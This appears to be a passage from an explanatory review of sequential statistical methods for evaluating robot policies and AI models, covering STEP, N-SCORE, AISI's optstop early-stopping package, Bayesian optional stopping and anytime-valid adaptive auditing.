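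probability of a false positive by round n ≤ α × n / N_max

This is a spending function, like those in clinical trials, with the results checked after every round. If α is 5% and N_max is 50, the allowance grows by 0.1 percentage points per round. Suppose the new policy succeeds and the baseline fails in each of the first four rounds. If the policies are equally good, the probability of this is at most 1/256, or 0.39%, which is within the 0.4% allowed by round four. Three such rounds have a probability of up to 1.6%, above the 0.3% allowed by then. A rule that had used none of its allowance could therefore stop after four such rounds but not after three.

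Within this limit, STEP makes the reject region as large as possible in each round, favouring scores that are least likely when the policies are equal. At some scores on the edge of the region, the evaluator stops only with a certain probability, which uses allowance that would otherwise be wasted. The computer computes the region and these probabilities before the experiment starts, so the evaluator only has to look up the current score during it.

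Unlike the two-trial example, STEP builds its regions forwards, from the first round to the last. It can do this because the spending function fixes in advance how much risk each round may add. The resulting rule is the best one only if the even spending schedule is the best schedule, and Snyder and colleagues chose that schedule as a reasonable starting point. They call STEP near-optimal because its stopping times were often close to those of an SPRT given the policies' success rates, which a real evaluator would not know.

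### Results on real and simulated robots

Snyder and colleagues compared STEP with two other sequential tests. One, by Tze Leung Lai, also sets a maximum number of rounds in advance but relies on a normal approximation. The other is an anytime-valid test based on an e-process, which needs no maximum. In simulations with up to 500 rounds, all three kept the false-positive rate within 5%. Barnard's test, a standard fixed-sample test for comparing two success rates, exceeded 5% when applied after every round.

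On hardware, a two-armed robot folded a red towel using an early and a later version of the same policy. The early version succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the later one in 92%. With a maximum of 50 rounds, STEP would have stopped after 19, saving 62 of the 100 trials. In another experiment, one policy cleaned up a spill, succeeding 80% of the time with a familiar towel and mug and 28% with unfamiliar ones. STEP would have stopped after eight rounds and the anytime-valid test after seven.

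These are single experiments, and a less favorable order of results could have delayed stopping. Snyder and colleagues therefore simulated 400 new sequences with the same success rates. STEP still took an average of 19 rounds for the towel, but for the spill it took 14.

The simulations also show that even easy comparisons take longer when the maximum is higher, because raising it from 50 to 500 rounds reduces the false-positive allowance per round from 0.1% to 0.01%. The average for the towel comparison rose from 19 rounds to 28, while the anytime-valid test needed 21 regardless of the maximum. Snyder and colleagues describe STEP's sensitivity to the maximum as very small, which fits the original towel data (19 rounds against 23) better than it fits these simulated averages.

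STEP's advantage is clearest in difficult comparisons. In a simulator, Snyder and colleagues tested two versions of Octo, an open-source robot policy, on three tasks with a maximum of 500 rounds each:

| Task | Success rates | STEP | Lai's test | Anytime-valid test | SPRT with known rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put spoon on towel | 8% and 39% | 36 | 36 | 33 | 26 |
| Put eggplant in basket | 40% and 56% | 131 | 125 | 192 | 128 |
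| Stack cubes | 0% and 3% | 225 | 417 | 329 | 135 |
| Total rounds | | 392 | 578 | 554 | 289 |

The 392 rounds are 32% fewer than with Lai's test and 162 fewer than with the anytime-valid test. In the final paper, Snyder and colleagues report these savings as up to 32% and more than 160 trials; the first preprint gave 40% and 200. The 162 trials are per policy, so the evaluator would save 324 across the two policies.

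All of the advantage over Lai's test came from the cube-stacking task, where one policy never succeeded. A normal approximation is inaccurate when success rates are close to zero, and STEP uses exact probabilities instead. In 400 simulated repetitions of the three tasks, STEP saved less on average, 26% relative to Lai's test and 18% relative to the anytime-valid test.

The closest comparison was between two open-source policies, Octo and OpenVLA, on a real robot that had to put a carrot on a plate. Octo succeeded in 68 of 100 trials and OpenVLA in 76, and every test was inconclusive. If those were the true success rates, even an SPRT designed for them would have to be allowed up to about 500 rounds to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. With a maximum of 100 rounds, no method had more than a 50% chance of detecting the hardest 10-point differences. An 8-point improvement reported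 from 50 trials per policy is therefore very weak evidence that one policy is better.

### N-SCORE: credit for partial progress

One way to learn more from each trial is to score how far the robot got. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, which accepts any score between 0 and 1. It is a betting method like those for question banks. After each round, the evaluator multiplies the evidence (the running total) by

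1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the baseline's, and ξ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. As before, the evaluator stops when the evidence reaches 1/α, here concluding that the new policy is better.

Suppose both policies fail to set a breakfast table, but the new one completes six of eight steps and the baseline completes two. If the test counts only successes, this round adds no evidence. With partial credit, the difference in scores is 0.5, and a bet of ξ = 0.5 multiplies the evidence by 1.25.

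If the next round has the opposite result, the evidence is multiplied by 0.75. The two rounds together leave it at 1.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.94 of its earlier value, although the policies are level again. A larger bet ξ makes the evidence grow faster when one policy is consistently ahead, but shrink more when the lead goes back and forth. To choose ξ, N-SCORE sorts past scores into bins, estimates how often each combination of bins occurs, and picks the bet that would make the evidence grow fastest. Crude bins may slow the test but can't invalidate it, because the evidence is calculated from the exact scores.

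*Beyond Binary Success* applies the test to data from LBM 1.0, a study of robot policies trained on many tasks. The comparison is between a pretrained policy fine-tuned for a task and a policy trained on that task alone. These are the total numbers of trials for five simulated and five hardware tasks, counting an undecided task at its full length:

| Method | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
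| All planned trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |
| Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting method, partial credit | 604 | 260 |

With partial credit, N-SCORE needed 70% fewer trials in simulation than the full 200 rounds per task, and 53% fewer than STEP. On hardware, it needed 43% fewer than the full 50 rounds per task and 24% fewer than STEP. The full lengths were arbitrary, so the comparisons with STEP are more informative. Most of the gain came from the partial-credit scoring, since the older betting method did about as well in simulation and better on hardware. When trials were scored only as success or failure, STEP was faster than N-SCORE.

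N-SCORE's own contribution is easier to see with continuous scores. On RoboArena, a benchmark in which several laboratories test policies on real robots, N-SCORE ranked four policies after 1,419 trials. The older betting method still could not separate two of them after 1,881 trials, and STEP, which used success or failure, also failed to separate two policies after 1,979. On simulated control tasks, N-SCORE needed about 5,600 of the full set of 28,000 trials, and the older method needed about 7,100.

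Partial credit also changes what the test measures. A policy that always completes seven of eight steps scores 88% but never finishes the job, while one that finishes 80% of the time and otherwise does nothing scores 80%. N-SCORE would eventually rate the first one better, which is useful to a researcher looking for promising methods but not to a restaurant that needs its tables set. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024), one policy flipped a pancake in all 23 trials but got it onto the plate in only four.

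Comparing many policies raises the multiple-testing problem again. Four policies form six pairs, so N-SCORE gives each pair a sixth of the permitted 5% error rate. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead redistributes the share of each settled comparison to those still open, and uses the current shares to choose which policy to run next. This halved the number of trials needed to rank four RoboArena policies. In artificial data with up to 5,000 trials per policy, the reduction was 8% for five policies and 37% for ten. Simulator predictions can set the initial shares without affecting the error guarantee, but they may not help much. In a towel-folding experiment, fairly accurate predictions reduced the total only from 204 trials to 195.

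AnyRank leaves policies unranked when the evidence is too weak. RoboArena's leaderboard method always gives a complete order, and it reversed the order of two policies, PG-FSQ and PG-Diff, as the data grew from 2,450 trials to 5,106. AnyRank left that pair undecided at both sizes.

### When conditions change during the test

STEP and N-SCORE both assume that starting conditions are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each trial's object positions, lighting and so on are a fresh random draw from the same distribution. This is hard to arrange with real robots. *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts a Google robot model to humanoid robots, warns that small differences in object placement, lighting or hardware wear can make a task considerably harder or easier.

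Kress-Gazit and colleagues saw how large such a change can be. A shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting positions. After a reorganisation of the laboratory, it failed all eight trials from the same positions. If its success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. Had they tested one policy before the move and an equally good one after it, a sequential test would probably have stopped quickly and led them to conclude that the first was better. In the spill experiment, a smaller gap was enough for a conclusion after eight rounds.

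Alternating between policies reduces the danger. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a study of how to fine-tune robot policies, the operator runs every policy from one starting condition, in random order, before moving on to the next condition, and doesn't know which policy is running. Wear, changes in lighting and lapses of attention affect all the policies about equally. This protects the comparison between them, but their measured success rates still combine trials from before and after a change. If a camera slips and only one policy is sensitive to its position, the comparison changes too. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, recommends recording the hardware and software configuration along with each outcome, which would help an evaluator find when something changed.

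When a test can stop early, the order of the starting conditions also matters. The towel experiment used five starting conditions, ten times each. An evaluator who finished one condition before starting the next would have seen only two of the five by round 19. Results can vary widely between conditions: in the shirt-folding data, two policies always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from another. Snyder and colleagues randomised the order of their trials so that hardware wear and other changes would affect all the settings equally. A random order also makes a test less likely to stop before most of the conditions have come up, but an evaluator still learns little about a sixth condition from repeated trials of five.

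Testing both policies from the same starting condition creates another dependence between their results, since a difficult scene may cause both to fail. *Beyond Binary Success* warns that dependence can raise the false-positive rate if one policy tends to succeed where the other fails. This could affect STEP, which calculates its probabilities as if results were independent. N-SCORE is less vulnerable because the expected value of its multiplier depends only on the difference between the policies' average scores. If each round uses a new random condition, N-SCORE's false-positive guarantee holds even when the two results within a round are related.

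Operators can also change the results. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe three members of their team watching a robot pour ice into a sink, put the cup down and knock it over. Two called it a failure and one a success. If a stricter operator takes over halfway through, the measured success rate can fall even though the robot hasn't changed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing detailed success criteria beforehand and having the same person or group score every trial. The scorers should not be the people who demonstrated the task for training, because they know how to arrange a scene so that the robot does well.

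A test run on faulty equipment can give a clear verdict without answering the intended question. In an earlier version of the carrot experiment, the software did not correctly pass on the policies' commands for rotating the gripper. Octo succeeded 61% of the time and OpenVLA 83%, and STEP would have declared OpenVLA better after 61 rounds. After Snyder and colleagues fixed the fault, the gap was 8 percentage points and 100 rounds were not enough for a verdict.

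## The UK AI Security Institute's optstop: stopping when the estimate is precise

STEP and N-SCORE stop when one robot policy is clearly better than another. An evaluator who only wants to report how often a model succeeds can instead stop when the estimate is precise enough. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, released optstop, an open-source Python package for doing this. It works with Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some evaluations of frontier models now use hundreds of millions of tokens. Optstop decides how many attempts to run, but does not limit how long a single attempt takes.

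### Repetitions, items and groupings

The evaluator plans a run as usual, for example 200 items with 10 repetitions each, and sorts the items into groupings. A grouping is typically one model on one task, though the evaluator can divide it further, for instance by difficulty. Optstop can skip an item's remaining repetitions or end a whole grouping. It does either when a credible interval, 97% by default, becomes narrower than a threshold, δ. With δ = 0.05, the interval must extend no more than about 2.5 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

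The threshold is hard to reach for a single item. If a model gets an item right 10 times out of 10, Pilditch's formula still gives an interval about 25 points wide, and the width falls below 5 points only after about 58 correct answers in a row. With 10 repetitions per item, most of the savings must therefore come from ending groupings early, unless the evaluator sets a looser threshold for items.

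For a grouping with pass/fail scores, optstop uses a hierarchical Bayesian model:

ln[θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)] = μ + σzᵢ

Here θᵢ is the AI model's success rate on item i, μ sets the success rate for a typical item, σ measures how much items differ, and zᵢ is item i's deviation, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The default prior for μ is centred on a 50% success rate and puts about 95% of its weight between 5% and 95%. An evaluator with results from an earlier run can centre the prior on them instead. At regular intervals during the run, optstop updates the statistical model and calculates a credible interval for the average of all the θᵢ.

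The hierarchical model lets optstop use results from other items to make the estimate for each one more stable. In a simplified version, suppose the estimate for a new item starts at 80%, based on the other items, and this counts as much as ten trials. One failure on the new item then lowers the estimate only to 73%, while ten failures lower it to 40%. This helps when a run stops early, because some items may have had only one trial.

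For ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, optstop estimates the most common rating and stops when that estimate is precise and the ratings are reasonably concentrated. If the ratings are spread out, it can stop once it has precisely estimated the spread. An evaluator can still report the average rating, but optstop does not check how precise that average is.

A second stopping rule applies when the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped narrowing. Optstop fits a straight line to the last 15 interval widths and stops if the slope is close to zero and not becoming steeper. An interval's width usually shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials, so it levels off in any long run, even if the estimate is still poor. AISI therefore overstates the case when it describes this as the point where the data can provide no more information.

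The default slope limit is so strict that this rule should seldom matter. If optstop updates its model every ten trials, an interval 5 points wide would meet the limit only after about 25,000 trials. Pilditch tested the rule on artificial data with a limit 100 times looser. All nine runs stopped, saving 75% to 81% of their trials, and the target width made little difference. Pilditch acknowledges that the rule's behaviour at the default setting is unknown.

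Evaluators can try optstop before letting it cut an evaluation short. In post-hoc mode, they apply it to a finished evaluation. In shadow mode, the evaluation runs to the end while optstop records where it would have stopped. AISI's *Early Stopping* explains that in live mode, optstop skips trials and Inspect logs the skipped trials. A live run can go slightly past the stopping point because trials already under way still finish. In one test, shadow mode put the stopping point at trial 247, and the live run ended at 259.

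### Nine tests in shadow mode

Pilditch tested optstop with three kinds of score at three levels of performance. For pass/fail scores, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered hard mathematics questions (about 5% correct), and GPT-4o answered questions from GPQA Diamond (50%) and MMLU (83%). For ratings and continuous scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did writing tasks with a limit of 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens, which produced low, middling and high scores. Each setting had 200 items, 10 repetitions and δ = 0.05, except that two GPQA items failed to load. Optstop would have stopped after the following numbers of trials, out of about 2,000:

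| Type of score | Low performance | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 318 | 815 | about 460 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | about 490 | 857 | 152 |
| Continuous | 54 | 142 | 100 |

The savings ranged from 57% to 97% and averaged 81%. Continuous scores needed the fewest trials because each one gives more information than a pass or fail. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score at the stopping point differed from the full run's score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

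Pilditch also compared the two versions of each run item by item and pooled the differences. The pooled effect of stopping early was +0.0003 (97% interval −0.002 to +0.003), which is good evidence that optstop does not consistently raise or lower scores. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in a pooled average, so the mean deviation of 0.006 is a better guide to what to expect from one run. When the nine settings were analysed separately, six showed a negligible difference by Pilditch's criteria and three were too uncertain to classify. The pooled analysis classifies those three as negligible too, because it assumes that stopping has a similar effect across settings.

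Both versions include the same early trials, so comparing them measures how much the remaining trials would have changed the result, not how far either score is from the model's true success rate.

The percentage of trials saved depends heavily on how many were planned. In a separate test, optstop stopped at trial 247 whether Pilditch had planned 250 trials or 500, so the saving was 1% in the first case and 51% in the second.

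The main experiment repeated every item ten times, which gave optstop more trials to save. A plan to run each of the 200 items once would already have used 90% fewer trials. Optstop would then have stopped early in only four of the nine settings, and its average saving would have been about 20%. AISI acknowledges that optstop saves less when fewer trials are planned, but points out that avoiding even a few is worthwhile when each one is long and expensive. The main experiment used only questions and writing tasks, so it did not test optstop on agents, where trials cost the most.

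Pilditch also calculated the estimates that fixed samples would have given at the same stopping points. Over 100 random orders of the items, the average estimate was within 0.017 of the full run's result for pass/fail scores and within 0.003 for continuous ones. A fixed sample of the right size would have done about as well, but the evaluator would have had to guess that size, which ranged from 54 to 857 trials.

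### Does Bayesian inference need a correction for early looks?

Optstop checks the results many times without making its threshold stricter. Doing this with an ordinary significance test would inflate the false-positive rate. Pilditch justifies the practice with the stopping rule principle, which holds that conclusions from data should not depend on the rule that ended data collection. The statistician George Barnard probably formulated the principle first, in the 1940s.

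Suppose two evaluators each see 3 successes in 12 trials. One planned to run 12 trials, while the other planned to stop at the third success, which came on trial 12. If p is the model's success rate, the probability of the results is proportional to p³(1 − p)⁹ in both cases, so two Bayesians with the same prior would reach the same posterior. A one-sided significance test of whether the success rate is below 50% gives a p-value of 7.3% for the first plan and 3.3% for the second, because p-values also depend on results that could have occurred but did not.

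The same reasoning applies to any rule based on the results so far. The rule would add one factor to Bayes' theorem, the probability of stopping at this point given those results. That probability is 1 whatever the model's success rate, so it cancels out.

Some Bayesians have concluded from this that researchers may properly collect data until they have proved their point or run out of "time, money, or patience", as Edwards and colleagues wrote in 1963. Rouder (2014) supported the Bayesian position with simulations in which posterior odds kept their meaning under optional stopping. If the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, among experiments that stop with odds of 10 to 1 for the alternative, the alternative is true ten times as often as the null.

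Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) replied in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* that such claims mix up three properties. One is that the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule, which holds if the prior was fixed beforehand. Another is Rouder's result about the odds, which holds on average over success rates drawn from the prior, but not necessarily for a model's actual rate. In the earlier betting example, 14 correct answers out of 17 favoured an accuracy of 70% over 50% by 24 to 1. But if the better models really have an accuracy of 60%, they are only 6.6 times as likely as a 50% model to give these answers.

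The remaining property is control of false positives. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two hypotheses' likelihoods, each averaged over any prior within that hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is a single exact value, the Bayes factor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 when the null is true, the same guarantee as an e-process. If the null covers a range of values, the 5% limit generally holds only on average over the null's prior, with exceptions such as a common Bayesian t-test.

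Many researchers choose priors partly for convenience, so Hendriksen and colleagues urge caution when a decision involves health or large sums of money. They cite simulations by de Heide and Grünwald in which optional stopping with some widely used priors made the odds seriously misleading for particular true values. They also argue that researchers can't rely on any of the three properties if the prior depends on the data or the stopping rule.

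Their analysis concerns hypothesis tests with Bayes factors, so it does not apply directly to optstop, which estimates a score. Their warning about priors does apply to how optstop handles individual items, because it bases the prior for each item on the success rate observed so far. Pilditch accepts that the stopping rule principle does not strictly cover this. The effect is probably small, since after ten trials the adjustable part of the prior counts for less than one trial. The model for groupings uses fixed priors, so the principle does apply to optstop's most important decisions.

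Coverage is how often the intervals contain the true value. Patra and Jha treat it as a separate guarantee from the internal consistency of Bayesian probabilities, which are only as good as the model and the prior. The stopping rule principle supports that consistency but does not guarantee coverage.

### Narrow intervals that miss

Pilditch used a simulation without early stopping to measure how often the model's 94% credible intervals contained the true average success rate. Each simulated benchmark had 20, 50 or 100 items with 10 repetitions each, and the items' success rates varied around the true average. For averages between 10% and 90%, the intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time. When every item had a true rate of exactly 0% or 100%, the intervals never contained it. Pilditch attributes the shortfall between 10% and 90% to limited samples, differences between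 items and the indirect way the model estimates the average.

A short calculation suggests that differences between items explain nearly all of the shortfall in coverage. Optstop's interval is for the items in the run and makes no allowance for a sample that happens to be easy or hard, but the simulation compared it with the average for the wider population of items. In the simulation, the choice of items contributed as much variance as the randomness of the model's answers, so the real error was about √2 times as large as the interval allowed for. A nominal 94% interval should then have about 82% coverage, close to what Pilditch found.

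More repetitions would make this worse. With 100 per item instead of 10, the interval would be about a third as wide, but it would contain the population average only about 43% of the time. It would still be a sound interval for the items in the run.

The difference is large in the GPQA test. After 815 trials, optstop's interval for GPT-4o's accuracy on the 198 questions was 5 points wide. A rough calculation gives a width of about 13 points for its accuracy on similar questions in general, and completing all 1,980 trials would reduce that only to about 12. An evaluator interested in the broader ability should therefore use the saved trials on new questions where possible. An evaluator who must guarantee a particular coverage, however often they check the results, can use a confidence sequence instead.

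### When successes are rare

A long run of failures narrows the credible interval, so optstop could stop just before a rare success. This matters in a test for a dangerous ability, where one success may be what the evaluator is looking for. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 50% chance of failing the first 70 (0.99⁷⁰ = 0.49). An evaluator who stopped there might conclude that the model cannot do the task, even though 70 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 4%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the evaluator needs 299 attempts if the success rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

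Optstop has a safeguard for this. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by 5 before comparing it with δ, so a 5-point threshold effectively becomes a 1-point threshold. It also makes the rule about levelling off five times as strict. Under the formula for single items, the safeguard raises the number of consecutive failures needed to stop from 58 to about 295. A model with a 1% success rate would fail 58 times in a row 56% of the time, but 295 times in a row only 5% of the time.

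The main experiment never triggered the safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5%. Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on artificial data in which 0.65% of trials were successes. Without the multiplier, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated the success rate at 2.7%, about four times too high. With a multiplier of 5, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. With larger multipliers, it used 1,590 to 1,920 of the 2,000 trials, and the estimate improved only slightly.

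However, this test switched the safeguard on below 10%, while the default is 1%. If optstop compares that limit with the same estimate, which was 2.7% at trial 120, the default would have left the safeguard off and the run would have stopped there. Evaluators who care about rare successes should therefore raise the limit or set a minimum number of trials.

An average can also hide the fact that a model reliably succeeds on a few items. A model that always solves 2 of 200 items and never solves the others averages 1%, but repeating the items it can't solve will never reveal the two it can. If optstop ended the grouping after 100 randomly chosen items, there would be a 25% chance that neither of the two had been tested. According to the abstract of Pilditch's conference paper, optstop preserves full benchmark coverage. Every item stays eligible for testing, but in four of the nine settings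 optstop would have stopped before trying them all.

### The order of the items

Optstop treats the trials in a grouping as exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability would be the same in any order. A benchmark sorted by difficulty breaks this assumption. If a model gets 90% of the first 100 items right and 30% of the next 100, its average is 60%, but a run that stops within the first 100 trials will report about 90%. Inspect can shuffle the items, but the evaluator has to turn this on.

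The nine main tests kept the items in a fixed order. Pilditch then replayed each one 15 times with the items shuffled. For pass/fail and continuous scores, the savings changed little, and the interval at the stopping point contained the full run's score in all 90 replays. (This again compares the shortened run with the full one, so it does not contradict the 80% coverage in the simulation.)

Ratings were much more sensitive to order. Shuffling raised their savings from 57–92% to 96–97%. At the middle setting, optstop had originally needed 857 trials but now stopped after trying only 30 to 90 items, and its estimate of the most common rating varied between 3.5 and 4.5 out of 10. An evaluator using optstop with ratings would be wise to replay a completed run in several orders before switching to live mode.

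Shuffling the items may not be enough when many trials run at once, because short attempts finish first. If a model's successes tend to be quicker than its failures, the early success rate will be too high. Waiting for every trial in a batch to finish before checking the results would avoid this.

If a task combines items of very different kinds, Pilditch recommends smaller groupings, such as one for each level of difficulty. Testing then stops for each grouping when its own estimate is precise, so results on easy items cannot end the testing of hard ones. But four groupings can need about four times as many trials as one if each must reach the same precision.

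## Adaptive audits: finding a failure early, certifying its absence late

In an adaptive audit, the auditor chooses each test case based on earlier results. People often look for faults this way. For example, someone testing a medical assistant notices two wrong answers about dosages and asks more questions about dosages. Optstop, however, assumes that earlier results do not influence the choice of test cases, and Pilditch warns that choosing them adaptively may make Optstop's stopping decisions invalid.

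Software can now run such searches. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes one that looks for recurring patterns of failure within a fixed number of probes. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports a search across 22 agent configurations and 10 benchmarks that collected 1,244 explained failures. Developers can use such a collection to see what goes wrong, but not to calculate how often users will meet a failure.

### Why the pass rate is not an average

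Suppose dosage questions make up 10% of what users ask. The model gets 50% of them right and 95% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 90.5%. An auditor who notices the weakness after 10 random questions and then asks 40 about dosages will see a pass rate of about 58%. One who notices it after 30 random questions and then asks 20 about dosages will see about 74%. The pass rate depends mainly on how soon the auditor found the weakness, so it doesn't estimate the model's accuracy for users or on dosages.

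Even the pass rate within one topic can be biased. An auditor who leaves a topic after a few lucky right answers never collects the data that would correct the high score. The topic with the lowest score at the end may have scored low partly through bad luck. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the combined bias from choosing what to sample, when to stop and which result to report can be positive or negative.

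As with question banks, the auditor can still estimate the overall average by drawing questions at random with known probabilities and weighting the answers to match. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used such weights and typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combined them with a confidence sequence. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, this method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative. An auditor who chooses questions on a hunch can't correct the estimate this way, because the probability of choosing each question is unknown.

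Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, has the same difficulty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that open-ended red teaming changes the test distribution as testers find new attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published attack success rates often estimate different quantities, so comparing them is weak evidence of which system is safer. For example, an attack that works on 2% of attempts has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts, and a tester could report either number as its success rate.

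### Two opposed null hypotheses

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) study what an auditor can prove while choosing cases freely and stopping at any time. They do not try to estimate an average. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a set share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a threshold q.

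The null hypothesis about the model is that no failure mode exists. The null hypothesis about the auditor is that this audit will find one within a budget of m cases, meaning that by case m at the latest, the auditor will be sampling only from subgroups that score below q and will keep doing so. The audit can run for longer than m cases.

If the auditor rejects the model's null, the system has failed. If the auditor rejects their own null, the system has passed this audit. The two hypotheses are not exact opposites:

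| | Auditor settles on failing subgroups by case m | Auditor does not |
|---|---|---|
| A failure mode exists | Model's null false, auditor's null true | Both false |
| No failure mode exists | Impossible | Model's null true, auditor's null false |

At most one of these hypotheses can be true, so the auditor can test each at the 5% level and still have at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true one.

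The model's null is stricter than it looks because it covers every sufficiently large set of inputs, including sets that nobody could describe. If a system always gives the same answer to the same question, one of these sets can contain every question it gets wrong. With q at 85%, errors can make up at most 15% of any set containing 5% of the inputs, so the system's overall error rate can be at most 0.75%, and even a system with 99% accuracy would have a failure mode. Rejecting the null is therefore most informative when the auditor can also say what the failing cases have in common, which the test does not establish.

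### Betting that a subgroup fails

To test the model's null, the auditor bets against the system, as in the question-bank tests. Each result multiplies an imaginary dollar by a likelihood ratio:

(probability of the result if accuracy is q − δ) / (probability of the result if accuracy is q)

Here δ is a gap the auditor chooses beforehand. With q = 85% and δ = 25 points, a wrong answer multiplies the total by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67 and a right one by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. The auditor fails the system when the total reaches $20. Three wrong answers in a row bring the total to only $18.96, but a fourth takes it past $20.

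When the model's null is true, every subgroup the auditor may pick has an accuracy of at least 85%, so the bet is never favourable. The running total is therefore an e-process, and the false-positive rate is at most 5%. The auditor does not need a sampling plan.

The auditor does have to draw each case at random from a large enough subgroup. Suppose a system always gets 75 questions wrong in a bank of 10,000 and the rest right. The worst subgroup of 500 questions scores exactly 85%, so the model's null is true. An auditor who picked out four of the 75 by hand would still reach $20 and wrongly report a failure mode.

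If the subgroup's true accuracy is 60%, the test takes about 16 cases. But if the accuracy is between 74% and 85%, the total tends to shrink even though the subgroup is a failure mode, because the results are closer to what the null predicts. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried a version that estimates the failure rate during the audit. It replaces q − δ with a weighted average of several possible accuracies, giving more weight to those that predicted the earlier results well.

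Suppose the candidates are 40%, 60% and 80%, weighted equally at first. The first bet is still on 60%, but the weighted average falls to 53% after one wrong answer and 49% after two. Three wrong answers now multiply the dollar by 2.67 × 3.11 × 3.43 = 28.4, so the auditor can stop one case earlier. If the subgroup's true accuracy is 75%, the weight moves towards 80% and the total eventually grows, though slowly. The guarantee still holds because the auditor fixes each bet before seeing the next answer.

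Late discovery causes a different problem. Suppose an auditor tests 40 cases from sound subgroups and sees 36 right answers and four wrong ones. With the fixed bet on 60%, the total falls to about $0.0002. If the auditor then finds a subgroup with 60% accuracy, it takes about 63 more cases to recover those losses and reach $20.

To avoid this, the auditor can divide the dollar among many starting points. If one cent is assigned to each of the first 100 cases, the cent first bet at case 41 has lost nothing on the earlier cases. It has to grow 2,000-fold, which takes about another 41 cases. This method adapts the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a classical way to detect a change in a process, and the auditor can combine it with the learned failure rate.

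### Why a pass has to wait

The auditor can reject the model's null as soon as the evidence is strong enough, in principle within the first few cases. A pass requires rejecting the auditor's null, and Zhou and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that no valid test of that null can have power greater than its permitted error rate before case m.

Suppose m is 40 and the system has answered the first 39 cases correctly in two audits that chose the same subgroups. From case 40 onwards, one auditor will continue to sample sound subgroups, while the other will move to a failing one and stay there. The first 39 results have the same probabilities in both audits, so any rule for passing the system early would pass it equally often in both. In the second audit the auditor's null is true, and a valid test can pass the system at most 5% of the time. The same limit must then apply to the first audit,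 where the auditor could do equally well by ignoring the results and passing 5% of systems at random.

An auditor can report a failure based on the subgroups already sampled, but a pass depends on what the auditor would find with the rest of the budget. Early results do not limit those later findings, because the auditor may change strategy at any time. An evaluator who instead draws random questions from a fixed bank can start to bound the overall error rate from the first answer, but that bound does not establish what an adaptive audit would find.

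Zhou and colleagues therefore start the test for a pass at case m, with a new dollar. The auditor now bets that accuracy is above q. If q is 85% and the bet is on 95%, a right answer multiplies the total by 1.12 and a wrong one divides it by 3. Reaching $20 then takes 27 right answers in a row. With m = 40, the first 39 answers don't count towards a pass even if they are all right, so the earliest possible pass is at case 66. Betting that the system never makes mistakes would lower the requirement to 19 right answers in a row, but one wrong answer would reduce the total to zero for good.

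### Simulated failures and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on 448 GPQA science questions. They simulated the answers, so they knew where the failures were. Accuracy in biology and physics was always at or above the 85% threshold. Accuracy in chemistry was 25–40% in the worst setting, 50–75% and 60–77% in two milder ones, and 92–96% in a setting with no failure mode. They ran 100 replicates of each setting, with a budget m of 40 and at most 250 cases per audit.

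The adaptive auditor was a program that retrained a small set of neural networks after every answer to predict which questions the system would get wrong, then used the predictions to choose the next case. For comparison, one fixed strategy sampled evenly from the known subgroups, another used predictions learned in advance from 30 extra cases, and an "oracle" had access to the locations of the failures.

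The oracle could reject the model's null after 15 to 25 cases. Among the tests that used the adaptive auditor, the one that both learned the failure rate and allowed for late discovery had the highest power. Allowing for late discovery helped little when the bet was fixed. When no failure mode existed, none of the methods reported one, and the adaptive auditors needed more cases than the fixed strategies to pass the system. Zhou and colleagues regard this as desirable because a better search finds weaker subgroups and makes it harder for a system to pass. The methods compared similarly with m at 10 and at 70.

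These failures were easy to detect. Chemistry makes up 42% of the questions, far above the 5% minimum, so even random sampling would often select it. In the worst setting, the system's overall accuracy was at most 75%, and an ordinary test of the average would have shown that it was below 85%. The auditor often chose the question with the lowest predicted accuracy, but the simulation avoided the problem of hand-picked questions because every question in the setting without a failure mode had at least an 85% chance of a right answer.

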